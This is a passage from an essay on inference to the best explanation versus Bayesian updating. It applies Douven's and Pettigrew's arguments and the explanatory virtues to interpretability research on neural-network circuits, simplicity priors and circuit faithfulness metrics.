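For example, suppose that publishing H₁ gains 35 points if it is true and loses 65 if it is false, so publishing raises the expected score only if H₁'s probability is above 0.65. After E, a researcher who uses the bonus rule has a credence of 0.67 and publishes, while one who uses Bayes' rule has a credence of 0.60 and waits. Before the experiment, both thought that H₁ would have a probability of 0.60 if E occurred. At that probability, publishing loses 0.4 × 65 − 0.6 × 35 = 5 points on average. Pettigrew extends the theorem to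 a series of decisions, provided that the evidence at each stage tells people which decision they face.

The argument about accuracy has the same structure. The Brier penalty, a standard measure of inaccuracy, takes the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for a true hypothesis, 0 for a false one), squares it and adds up the results. After E, the penalties in the example are:

| Rule | Penalty if H₁ is true | Penalty if H₂ is true | Average, with H₁ at 0.60 |
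|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule (0.60 and 0.40) | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.480 |
| Bonus rule (0.67 and 0.33) | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.489 |

The bonus rule is more likely to be accurate than the other rule, because H₁ is more likely to be true. But it adds more to the penalty when H₁ is false than it removes when H₁ is true, enough to make its average penalty higher.

Douven objects that these averages use the credences the person is about to give up, and that people want credences that are actually accurate, not just expected to be. Pettigrew answers that expected value is the best guide people have when they don't know the outcome. For example, people choose the painkiller they expect to work best because they care about their actual pain. He adds that anyone who has information their credences don't reflect should update on it first.

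R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew proved a further theorem that avoids averages, and Michael Nielsen later corrected and improved it. If someone combines a prior with any rule other than Bayes' rule, there is another prior which, combined with Bayes' rule, would have been more accurate in total however things turned out. No combination that includes Bayes' rule has this defect. The result holds for every measure of accuracy that is continuous and strictly proper. A measure is strictly proper if any coherent set of credences has a better expected score than any other set, when the expectation is calculated with those coherent credences. The result also holds however much weight people put on accuracy now or later. It leaves open whether to change the prior or the rule.

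### Douven's simulations

Douven argues for the bonus from its performance in simulations. In his basic simulation, a coin's bias, or probability of landing heads, is one of eleven values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and each value starts with the same prior. One learner uses Bayes' rule after every toss. The other adds a bonus of 0.05 for the bias closest to the proportion of heads so far. Douven ran 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses for each bias and recorded when each learner's credence in the true bias first rose above 0.9, and when it rose above 0.9 and stayed there.

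The learner with the bonus was faster on both counts. For most biases, it typically passed 0.9 around the hundredth toss, while the Bayesian typically passed it much later. If the coin always landed heads, the learner with the bonus needed nine fewer tosses. The difference was statistically significant for every bias that Douven tested this way except 0.1.

The bonus slightly raised the average Brier penalty, a measure of inaccuracy, for most biases, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The bonus also often goes to a false hypothesis early on. A fair coin has only about a 25% chance of landing heads exactly five times in ten tosses, so after ten tosses the bonus has about a 75% chance of going to the wrong bias. Douven doesn't claim that these results show the bonus is better overall, because he thinks the right balance between speed and accuracy depends on the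 situation.

Pettigrew argues that this measure of speed is not worth much, because a foolish rule does even better on it. A learner who follows the foolish rule waits for ten tosses, becomes certain that the bias equals the proportion of heads so far, and never changes their mind. If they ever find the truth, they do so on the tenth toss. The rule does well because the measure takes into account when a rule tends to succeed but not how often it fails.

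In a later simulation by Douven, which Pettigrew also discusses, the learner with the bonus was more likely to have the lower Brier penalty at every checkpoint from 100 to 1,000 draws. But its advantage was usually small, and when it did worse, it usually did much worse, as in the table above. Pettigrew compares this to a treatment with three equally likely outcomes: a very small benefit, a small benefit and severe harm. Few people would choose such a treatment, even though it would probably help.

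Douven's most realistic simulation involves doctors in intensive care. Each patient has a condition with eleven possible values, and one test result arrives per unit of time. A doctor intervenes as soon as their credence in one value passes 0.9. The patient's risk of death rises with time, the right intervention lowers it, and a wrong one raises it. At the start there are 200 doctors. Fifty use Bayes' rule, 50 use the fixed bonus, and the rest use two other rules that reward explanatory power. After every doctor has treated 100 patients, the simulation keeps and duplicates the more successful half of the doctors. This continues for 100 generations, and Douven ran the simulation 100 times.

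The Bayesians consistently died out. Doctors with a fixed bonus were the largest group at the end, with an average bonus of about 0.01. Their patients' average chance of survival was 0.873, compared with 0.871 and 0.872 for the two other rules. But the number of fixed-bonus doctors fell sharply in the early generations, when their bonuses averaged about 0.125, and in some simulations they died out too. So a bonus can work well, but it does harm if its size doesn't suit the situation.

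The simulation doesn't show that the doctors should have abandoned Bayes' rule. Pettigrew objects to a related game, in which players must declare an answer when their credence passes 0.9, because a Bayesian wouldn't choose that threshold. If a right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, a Bayesian would answer at any credence above 0.5. The same objection applies to the doctors. The best time to intervene depends on how fast the patient is getting worse, but every doctor had to wait for a credence of 0.9. A bonus gets a doctor past 0.9 sooner, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold, but the simulation didn't include a Bayesian with a lower threshold. Douven suggests that long-term side effects might make 0.9 the right threshold, but the scores counted only survival.

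### A test in economic models

In *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors* (2025), De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes tested explanation-based rules on a simulated stock market in which traders follow four strategies. The hypotheses were 289 possible settings for one of the strategies, all with the same prior. They simulated 10,000 price histories for each setting to estimate the probability of different combinations of average price and variability under that setting. They then chose a true setting, applied each rule to some evidence, and measured how close the resulting credences came to the truth and how well they predicted prices.

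One of the explanation-based rules, though not Douven's, did best in 15 of 20 scenarios, and Bayes' rule did best in three. The winning rule gives every hypothesis a credence in proportion to P(E | H) × P(H | E). When the priors are equal, P(H | E) is proportional to P(E | H), so the rule squares the likelihoods. In the example with H₁ and H₂, it would give H₁ a credence of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. Bayes' rule would give the same answer if E had occurred in two independent experiments, so the winning rule treats one result as if it were two independent results.

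The choice of evidence probably favoured this rule. De Pretis and colleagues always used the outcome that the true setting made most probable, so chance never produced an unusual result, and unusual results are where overconfidence tends to do the most harm. Their results are therefore weak evidence about experiments affected by chance. Even with this likely advantage, the winning rule sometimes did worst, and they reject sweeping claims for either approach.

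### Explanation within Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule can already account for explanatory quality. Pettigrew notes that H₁ is more probable than H₂ exactly when its prior times its likelihood is larger, so a better explanation can receive more credence through a higher prior or a higher likelihood. He recalls seeing a shadow leave a bathroom that he and a friend had thought was empty. The friend concluded it was a ghost, while Pettigrew thought they had missed the friend's mother going in. They may have disagreed about how probable ghosts were to begin with, or about how probable such a shadow would be if there were ghosts.

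*Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* distinguishes two versions of this approach. On the first, people can't calculate most probabilities, so they use the quality of an explanation as a rough guide to its prior and likelihood. Critics object that anyone who can do the calculation could then do without explanation. On the second, a reasonable person must give better explanations higher priors or likelihoods. This makes explanation more important, but defenders of this version have to show that the qualities that make an explanation better are signs of truth. Cabrera argues that some of them make a hypothesis more informative without making it more probable.

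The philosophers William Roche and Elliott Sober raise a different problem, arguing that the power to explain evidence is not itself evidence of truth. Suppose 600 of 1,000 heavy smokers in a study have lung cancer, so the probability that Smith, another heavy smoker, has it is 0.6. Learning that smoking causes cancer does not change this probability.

Kevin McCain and Ted Poston reply that the causal explanation makes the 0.6 more stable. If researchers then found 100 more heavy smokers, all without cancer, someone who knew only the frequencies would lower the estimate to 600 / 1,100, or about 0.55. Someone who also knew that smoking causes cancer should lower it less. This is plausible, but it shows that an explanation can stabilise other credences, not that the explanation itself is more likely to be true.

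### Belief without extra credence

*Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* uses the idea of stability to defend the view that explanation matters for full belief. It rejects the Lockean thesis that you are justified in believing a claim whenever your credence in it is rational and high enough, partly because of an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak. Either Jake or Barbara stole your phone. Your only evidence about which of them did it is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, so your credence that Jake did it should be 10/11, or about 0.91. Buchak argues that you still shouldn't believe he did it.

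Now suppose that men and women are equally likely to steal phones, but you learn that the phone contained pictures proving that Jake had committed a crime, and this also raises your credence that he took it to 0.91. Here it seems reasonable to believe that he did. According to the paper, this is because his motive helps you understand the theft in a way that the statistic doesn't.

The paper then adopts the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's view that justified belief requires a credence that is high and stable, meaning that it would stay high if you learned anything you consider possible. If good explanations have more stable credences, they can be more worthy of belief without being more probable. The argument is weakest where it infers that good explanations have stable credences because they stabilise other credences. The paper supports this step with W. V. Quine's observation that people prefer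 to revise their beliefs as little as possible. That may explain why people hold on to a useful theory, but it is only a weak reason to think the theory true.

The best explanation should also have a minimum credence before one believes it. Nevin Climenhaga shows that always believing the best explanation can lead to contradictions. In his example, one coin toss picks a pair of urns and a second picks an urn from that pair. If the first toss is heads, the pair is an all-white urn and an all-black urn. If it is tails, half the balls are black in one urn and three-quarters are black in the other. You then draw a black ball. Among the urns, the all-black one explains this best. But tails explains it better than heads, because it gives a black ball a probability of 0.625 instead of 0.5. These two beliefs contradict each other, because tails rules out the all-black urn. The credences are consistent,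 at 0.44 for the all-black urn and 0.56 for tails, so believing only claims with a credence above 0.5 would avoid the contradiction.

Cabrera separates explanation from truth more completely. On his view, scientists should use inference to the best explanation to decide which hypotheses to accept, that is, to commit to as a basis for research. They can accept a hypothesis in this sense while giving it a low credence.

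### Two accounts of one circuit

Suppose two accounts of a circuit for the two-name task fit every experiment so far equally well. The unified account is that the circuit always discards the repeated name and outputs the other. The patchwork account is that it follows a separate rule for each sentence pattern. The unified account is more illuminating because it shows what the patterns have in common. This example uses invented numbers and, for simplicity, ignores the possibility that both accounts are wrong. Each account has a prior of 0.5, and the latest result has a probability of 0.8 under either.

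| View | Credence in the unified account | What the view permits |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.1 | 0.56 | Extra credence because the account explains better |
| Priors and likelihoods | 0.50 | A higher credence only if illuminating accounts have been true more often, or for a similar reason |
| Full belief | 0.50 | No belief yet, though illumination could help justify belief if the credence were high |
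| Acceptance | 0.50 | Using the account to guide further research |

The bonus accumulates if the researcher adds it after each experiment, as Douven's simulated learners did. After ten results that both accounts predict equally well, the credence in the unified account reaches 0.85. If the researcher treats the ten results as one piece of evidence and adds the bonus once, the credence is 0.74. Bayes' rule gives 0.50 in both cases.

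A fixed bonus is also sensitive to irrelevant details. In the example with H₁ and H₂, suppose the researcher tosses a fair coin during the experiment and includes the outcome in the evidence. This halves both likelihoods, so the products become 0.15 and 0.10. Under Bayes' rule the change cancels out, and H₁ stays at 0.60. But with a bonus of 0.1, H₁'s credence rises from 0.67 to 0.25 / 0.35, or about 0.71. The two other rules in Douven's hospital simulation avoid this problem because their bonuses depend on the factor by which a hypothesis raises the probability of the evidence. For the same reason, they would give both accounts of the circuit the same bonus and leave each at 0.50.

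None of the simulations tested whether a more illuminating explanation is more likely to be true. In Douven's coin experiments, the best explanation was the bias closest to the observed proportion of heads. In the stock-market test, which explanation counted as best depended on priors and likelihoods. By these standards, the two accounts of the circuit explain the results equally well. So even if the simulations justified giving extra credence to the explanation that best fits the evidence, they would not justify giving it to the more illuminating account.

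A bonus counts the same evidence twice when the prior or the likelihood already reflects what the bonus is for. In the example with H₁ and H₂, H₁ was the better explanation because it made E more probable. The likelihood ratio of 1.5 already reflected that, and the bonus raised the ratio to 2. The same can happen with the prior. If a researcher gives the unified account a prior of 0.6 because it is simple, and then adds a bonus of 0.1 for its simplicity, its credence rises to 0.64 without any further grounds.

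A researcher who learns something new, for instance that unified accounts were right in 60 of 100 similar disputes, can use it without double counting. It is ordinary evidence and belongs in the prior. A bonus on top of it would need a different defence, such as Douven's argument that a bonus of the right size gives better results in a particular setting. To make that case for circuits, researchers would have to find the right size by testing different bonuses on networks whose mechanisms they already know.

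How much credence the unified account deserves also depends on why it is more illuminating. If it only adds detail to its rival, such as how three heads carry the answer rather than just the fact that they do, then it implies the rival and can't be more probable. If it is more illuminating because it predicts what the circuit would do with a new sentence pattern, researchers can test that prediction. Suppose the probability that the network gives the right name on the new pattern is 0.9 under the unified account and 0.3 under the patchwork account. If the network gets it right, Bayes' rule raises the credence in the unified account from 0.50 to 0.75 without any bonus for being the better explanation.

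## Which qualities of an explanation are signs of truth

A good explanation can have a higher prior or likelihood, without a separate bonus for being good, but only because of qualities that make it more likely to be true. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a list of such qualities for interpretability, motivated partly by a dispute over one small network trained on an algebra task. Two teams gave explanations of how the network worked that both looked valid but contradicted each other.

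Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a quality an explanatory virtue if it is a reliable sign of truth, and an explanatory value if scientists prize it in practice. Scientists may prize qualities that have nothing to do with truth, so each quality needs an argument that it is a sign of truth.

### Four sources of virtues

The list draws on four accounts of explanation. Bayesian accounts contribute accuracy, precision and prior probability. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn valued accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. The physicist David Deutsch wants explanations that are hard to vary, meaning nobody can easily adjust them to fit whatever happens. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that an explanation deduces what happened from premises that include a general law.

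Five of the virtues concern the relation between an explanation H and a set of results x, made up of x₁ to xₙ:

- accuracy = P(x | H)
- co-explanation = log [P(x | H) / (P(x₁ | H) × … × P(xₙ | H))]
- precision = the average of log P(x | H) over the results to expect if H is true
- unification = the average co-explanation over those same results
- fruitfulness = P(x′ | H), where x′ is data that nobody had when they thought of H

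Accuracy is another name for the likelihood. Co-explanation measures how much better H predicts the results together than it would if they were unrelated.

Suppose that, under both the unified and patchwork accounts of the two-name circuit, ablating a certain head has a 0.1 probability of ruining the network's answers on one sentence pattern and the same probability of ruining them on another (all the numbers are invented). Under the patchwork account, each pattern has a separate rule, so the two results are independent and the probability of both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Under the unified account, a head that matters for one pattern probably matters for the other. If the first result occurs, the second has a probability of 0.9, so the probability of both is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

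The unified account's co-explanation is log₂(0.09 / 0.01), or about 3.2 bits, and the patchwork account's is zero. The likelihood ratio for the pair of results is 0.09 / 0.01 = 9, which would raise the credence in the unified account from 0.50 to 0.90. The two accounts predict each result equally well on its own, so the whole ratio comes from co-explanation. A researcher who multiplied the odds by nine for accuracy and by nine again for co-explanation would count the same fact twice and reach a credence of 0.99.

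Linking results in this way can also count against the unified account. The probability that only the first result would occur was 0.01 under the unified account and 0.09 under the patchwork account, so that outcome would have moved the odds just as far in the other direction, toward the patchwork account.

### Likelihood, prior or neither

Precision and unification are averages over possible results, so they don't depend on the actual result and can't be evidence by themselves. Suppose one account gives an experiment's expected outcome a probability of 0.9 and a vaguer one gives it 0.5. Their precisions are about −0.47 and −1 bits. If the expected outcome occurs, the odds shift by a factor of 1.8 towards the precise account. If it doesn't, they shift by a factor of 5 towards the vaguer one. Precision makes an account easier to test, but until someone runs the test, it isn't a reason to think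 the account is true.

Fruitfulness becomes part of the likelihood once new data arrive. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that people usually value successful predictions more than explanations of known facts, citing the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers saw starlight bend around the sun as general relativity had predicted. Bayes' rule treats old and new data alike, but researchers may have chosen their explanation because it fitted the old data. If they tried 20 false variants, each with an independent 5% chance of fitting by luck, there was a 64% chance that at least one would fit. The one they chose still has only a 5% chance of passing an equally strict new test.

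An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase this quantity:

log P(x | H) − k(H)

Here k(H) is the explanation's complexity. If both terms are in bits, raising 2 to the power of this expression gives P(x | H) × 2^(−k(H)), the likelihood multiplied by a prior that favours simplicity. A hard-to-vary explanation is therefore one that is more probable than its close variants by ordinary Bayesian standards, though a very different explanation might be more probable still.

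Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an example from Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. Stories about other gods with other griefs would predict the same winters, so credence has to be split among all these variants. If ten equally good variants have a combined credence of 0.5, each gets 0.05. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis has few such variants, because changing the tilt changes the predicted seasons. In interpretability, a sparse autoencoder may include features that barely affect the network's output, and researchers could change what they say about those features with little loss of predictive accuracy.

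Appealing to general laws can raise an explanation's prior if those laws have independent support. There is some evidence that different networks share regularities. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes image generators with different designs that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and language models whose representations become more like those of vision models as the language models improve. But it also cites work in which the apparent convergence depended on how researchers measured similarity. A law that holds under only one measure gives little support to an explanation of a new network.

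| Virtue | Place in Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, co-explanation, fruitfulness | Likelihood |
| Simplicity, appeal to laws | Prior, if simple or lawful mechanisms are in fact more common |
| Being hard to vary | Likelihood and simplicity combined |
| Precision, unification | Neither, so they need a separate defence |

### Three measures of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation. Conciseness is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down, given some background theory. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation.

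Parsimony, description length and the length of the shortest program can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder explains an activation with 20 features from a dictionary of 1,000, and another explains it equally well with 15 features from a dictionary of a million. The second explanation is more parsimonious because it uses fewer features. But picking one item out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits and one out of a million takes about 20, so naming the features takes about 200 bits for the first explanation and 300 for the second. Ranking by shortest program can give a third result. A table of all 144 sums of two hours on a clock face is long when written out, but a very short program can generate it.

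Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging sparse autoencoders by description length instead of by the number of active features discouraged them from needlessly splitting one feature into several narrower ones, gave a principled way to choose the dictionary size, and made the resulting explanation unique. These are good reasons to use description length, but a rule that always picks one explanation can still pick the wrong one, as the preference for small circuits did in the two-pathway network.

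Description length leads naturally to a prior in which a description n bits long has probability 2^(−n), the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. An explanation that is 10 bits shorter than its rival then starts with odds of 2^10, or 1,024, to 1 in its favour. Three independent results that each favoured the rival by 10 to 1 would only bring the odds back to about even.

Ten bits is a tiny difference, since ordinary computer text uses eight bits for each English letter. Under this prior, which halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, one extra letter would make an explanation 256 times less probable. A researcher could reverse the ranking by inventing a short word for the longer explanation's main idea. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) conclude that there is no encoding-independent fact about which models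 are simple.

Counting parameters can be a misleading way to judge simplicity. The family of curves sin(αx) looks simple because it has only one adjustable number, α, but it can fit almost anything. For any number of suitably placed points, some value of α makes the curve positive at whichever points we choose and negative at the rest.

Kolmogorov complexity reduces the dependence on language but doesn't remove it. Switching programming languages changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for huge data sets. But if two accounts of a circuit differ by 10 bits, that amount could easily be larger than the difference. Nobody can calculate exact Kolmogorov complexity in general, because no procedure always finds the shortest program.

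### Whether training favours simple functions

A prior favouring simple mechanisms would be well justified if networks tended to learn them. Most of the research instead concerns the claim that networks tend to learn simple functions, meaning simple relations between input and output.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. The best rule minimizes the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to describe the data once the rule is known. Suppose a complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a crude shortcut but saves 0.1 bits on each example. The complex rule gives a smaller total only when there are more than 10,000 examples. Marty and colleagues predicted that networks would rely on simple shortcuts when data are scarce and switch to complex features as data grow. On a partly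 artificial benchmark, networks went through the same sequence of solutions as ideal compressors. If this holds for language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, their simplicity bias still allows very complex rules.

The bias can be strong enough to make transformers fail. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work on functions of ones and zeros in which researchers used the bias to build noisy data sets that transformers failed to learn from.

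Learning theory gives less support for treating simplicity as a sign of truth than people often suppose. Classical theorems show that if a model is chosen from a sufficiently limited class, its error on the training data is probably close to its error on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that these theorems concern the class, which can be limited and still consist entirely of complicated models. The theorems also don't explain the success of large networks, because training doesn't choose these networks from a limited class. They can fit even randomly labelled images almost perfectly.

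A popular alternative explanation is that training picks the simplest of the many models that fit the data. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a class of models to success on new data, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no similar theorem for the simplicity of a single model. The closest results make assumptions about the data. For example, *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) proves that if a short program generated the data without noise, the network with the shortest description among those that fit the data will probably have low error on new data. Ordinary training may not find that network, and the data may not come from a short program.

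### Whether training favours simple mechanisms

Two networks can compute the same function with mechanisms of very different complexity, as the skull networks did. Kumar and colleagues propose that ordinary training tends to produce fractured entangled representations. "Fractured" means the network handles one concept, such as how to add, with several disconnected mechanisms where one would do, like a program full of copied and pasted code. "Entangled" means mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. Kumar and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about large models, but their evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture.

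*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) finds that ordinary training can produce well-organised mechanisms in these picture-drawing networks, but only in a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. A researcher's prior for a well-organised mechanism should therefore depend on the network's design as well as its task.

A counting argument in *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) shows that compact mechanisms can't be the default. There are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, so most settings of a network's weights have no short description. For example, fewer than one in 500 strings of n bits has a description at least 10 bits shorter than the string. If networks do have compact mechanisms, training must have selected them from a great many alternatives. The essay *deep learning as program synthesis* conjectures that training does select them, and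 that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple algorithms built from reusable parts.

Several studies have found compact algorithms in neural networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained on clock-style addition represents numbers as waves and combines them using trigonometric identities, much like the small transformer described earlier.

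Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months as a circle, which makes counting around a circle of twelve the natural guess. When Feucht and colleagues patched the activations from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the full sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases (counting those where it added an extra 100), and it never gave a month. Counting around a circle would not have required the model to represent 14.

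The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in their layer's multilayer perceptron, take part in adding numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The model has to do ordinary addition anyway, so reusing it for months and converting the result is probably simpler for the network as a whole than learning a separate way to count around a circle. Counting around a circle may still look simpler for months alone. A researcher who measures simplicity one task at a time can therefore give the higher prior to the wrong account.

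Other studies have found collections of rules of thumb. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to some pattern, such as a result within a certain range. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) contrasts this with earlier accounts based on a single coherent algorithm.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked language models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The proper method is to convert both lengths to one unit. A cruder method combines two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. In this example, the cues conflict. Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple statistical models to see which information best predicted how strongly a language model preferred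 one answer. The table shows the share of the variation in this preference that each statistical model predicted for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. In the close comparisons, the longer length was at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

| Information used | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The true ratio of the lengths | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Both lengths in the same unit | 0.69 | 0.04 |
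| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Interventions supported the same conclusion. Altering the activations that matched the differences in number and in unit shifted the answers more effectively than altering those that matched the converted lengths. The models may still do some exact conversion alongside the heuristics.

The heuristic account of these comparisons is simple, since it needs only two cues and a weight for each, but the method it describes sometimes gives the wrong answer. Researchers who expect a network to do a task properly may mistake that expectation for a preference for simplicity.

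The evidence for algorithms and the evidence for heuristics may also conflict less than the labels suggest. Feucht and colleagues found that their 28 neurons form groups, each of which tracks the sum in a cycle of a certain length, such as 10. Sasaki and colleagues list such patterns among the heuristics others have found in arithmetic. A neuron that responds to sums with a certain last digit could count as a heuristic or as part of an algorithm.

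This record supports at most a modest preference for compact mechanisms. The size of that preference can greatly change the conclusion. Suppose a result favours a heuristic account over a compact one by 20 to 1. If the compact account started with odds of 2 to 1 in its favour, its credence falls to about 0.09. If it started with odds of 1,024 to 1 because its description was 10 bits shorter, its credence is still about 0.98.

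### Truth or ease of understanding

A complete record of a network's calculations on each input is an explanation that is certainly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate this record as fully accurate and precise but deny that it is a good explanation, mainly because it is no simpler than the network. Nobody doubts the record, so simplicity can't be a sign of truth in this case. People want a simpler explanation because they can't follow the record.

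A short explanation isn't necessarily easy to understand. In their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a compressed computer file is no easier to understand than the original, and say that explanations are the compressions that help people understand. *Evaluating Explanations* suggests another possible virtue, local decodability, which means that someone can look up one part of an explanation without working through the rest. This would make an explanation more useful, but it is hard to see why the explanation would be more likely to be true.

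Ease of understanding can also distort the evidence about which mechanisms are common, because researchers who search for tidy mechanisms are more likely to find and publish them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* observes that interpretability relies more on human judgement than on mathematical laws. It says researchers still need to work out when several assumptions hold, including that features correspond to directions in a network's activations and that circuits occupy particular parts of the network.

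Suppose 30 of 100 behaviours have compact mechanisms and 70 have messy ones, and researchers publish 80% of the compact ones but only 10% of the messy ones. The literature would then describe 24 compact mechanisms and seven messy ones, and a reader who took their prior from it would put the probability that a mechanism is compact at 0.77 instead of 0.30. Nobody knows the real publication rates, but the literature probably does overrepresent compact mechanisms.

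Researchers could test whether clarity is a sign of truth by asking people to rate the clarity of rival accounts of networks whose mechanisms are already known. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't offer such a test. They hope readers will agree that the virtues they propose are signs of truth, and refer to the philosopher Samuel Schindler for the detailed argument.

### The argument from informativeness

Van Fraassen, who also devised the bonus rule, raised a more general objection to treating explanatory virtues as signs of truth. He distinguished virtues that give people more reason to believe a theory from virtues that make it more informative. The argument runs as follows:

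1. If one theory gives all the information in another and more besides, it is no more likely to be true.
2. A feature of a theory is a reason to believe it only if it makes the theory more likely to be true.
3. So being more informative is no reason to believe a theory.

Better explanations often make more claims about the world, so being a better explanation would be no reason for belief. For example, "these three heads carry the name because an earlier head marks the repeated one" explains more than "these three heads carry the name", but it can't be more probable because it includes that claim.

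One reply is that the first premise applies only when a theory includes everything its rival claims. Newton's theory explained why planets speed up as they approach the sun, but it replaced Kepler's laws instead of adding to them, since it implies that they hold only approximately. Likewise, the unified and patchwork accounts of a circuit cannot both be true, so either could be more probable.

Another reply is that the argument would rule out too much. Adding any uncertain belief to a set of beliefs makes it less likely that the whole set is true. If that were a reason to reject a belief, nobody should believe that a card drawn at random will not be the king of hearts, although the probability is 51/52. Every kind of uncertain reasoning, not just explanation, involves accepting some risk of error in order to have any beliefs about the world.

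A detailed theory can gain proportionally more from evidence than a general claim it implies, though it can never become more probable than that claim. Suppose the claim that three attention heads carry the name has a prior of 0.4, with 0.1 for the detailed account, in which an earlier head marks the repeated name, and 0.3 for all the other ways the three heads could do it. A new result has a probability of 0.9 on the detailed account, 0.3 on the other ways, and 0.1 if the three heads don't carry the name. The result raises the probability of the detailed account from 0.1 to about 0.38, nearly four times its prior, and that of the general claim from 0.4 to 0.75, nearly twice its prior.

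| Hypothesis | Prior | Credence after the result |
|---|---|---|
| The three heads carry the name, with the detailed account | 0.10 | 0.375 |
| The three heads carry the name in some other way | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| The three heads don't carry the name | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Credence in the detailed account has almost quadrupled, while credence that the three heads carry the name in some way has risen from 0.40 to 0.75. The detail made the account riskier beforehand and let it gain more credence when its prediction came true. Van Fraassen is right that the detail wasn't itself a reason to believe the account, but the successful prediction was.

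His first premise also limits what a simplicity prior can do. "One head carries the answer" is simpler than "at most three heads carry the answer", but it can't be more probable, because it implies the second claim. A researcher who thinks simple mechanisms are more common has to compare "one head" with an alternative that excludes it, such as "two or three heads".

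## Methods for scoring rival explanations

An explanation can be simple and informative without matching the network, so researchers have devised scores to measure the match. Many of these scores are percentages, which shouldn't be read as probabilities that the explanation is correct. For example, a circuit that recovers 87% of a network's performance doesn't have an 87% chance of being the right circuit. A score should change someone's credence in an explanation only to the extent that correct explanations get that score more or less often than incorrect ones.

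### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) explains how GPT-2 Small does the two-name task using a circuit of 26 attention heads. One group of heads detects the repeated name, a second group makes a third group attend less to it, and the third group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit also contains heads that lower the correct name's score, and backup heads that take over if researchers remove the main copying heads.

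The network gives each possible next word a logit, a number that is higher for more probable words. Wang and colleagues measured performance, F, as the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, averaged over many sentences. For the whole network M, F is 3.56. To run the circuit C alone, they replaced the activations of all other heads with their average values on sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name repeats but keeps the grammar. They left the multilayer perceptrons in place, so the circuit's score includes their contribution.

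Their first criterion, faithfulness, is that the circuit should perform about as well as the network:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

The gap between the circuit's performance and the full network's was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the network's performance. A small gap shows that the circuit has what it needs to do the task under this ablation, but it doesn't rule out other pathways. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right name. Its gap was only 0.1, so someone who judged by faithfulness alone would choose it over the more complete circuit.

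Completeness addresses this problem by damaging the circuit and the network in the same way. For every set K of the circuit's components, the following difference should be small:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the two-pathway network described earlier, the circuit {A} is perfectly faithful. But removing A leaves the circuit empty while the network still works through B, so a completeness test reveals the missing pathway.

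However, 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and found only small differences for their circuit. They then built up sets one component at a time to make the difference as large as possible, and found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the network's whole score of 3.56. An incomplete circuit can therefore pass if the search is not thorough enough. The full circuit also looked much more complete than the simpler one on the easier checks, but the harder search found similarly large differences for both.

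Minimality requires every component v to matter after the removal of some set K of other components:

minimality of v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every head passed the minimality test, though removing some of them changed the task score by only about 1% of the network's performance. A high minimality score rules out a component that never affects the task. But researchers can choose a different K, the set of other components to remove first, for each component they test, so a backup head can pass even if it does nothing until they remove the main heads. Minimality is therefore weak evidence that a component contributes when the network is intact.

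### How the ablation changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored the same GPT-2 circuit in several other reasonable ways. The score, the percentage of the network's logit difference that the circuit recovers, was 87% in the original test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Higher |
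| Replace activations with ones from another sentence instead of averages | Lower, though not clearly so for connections |
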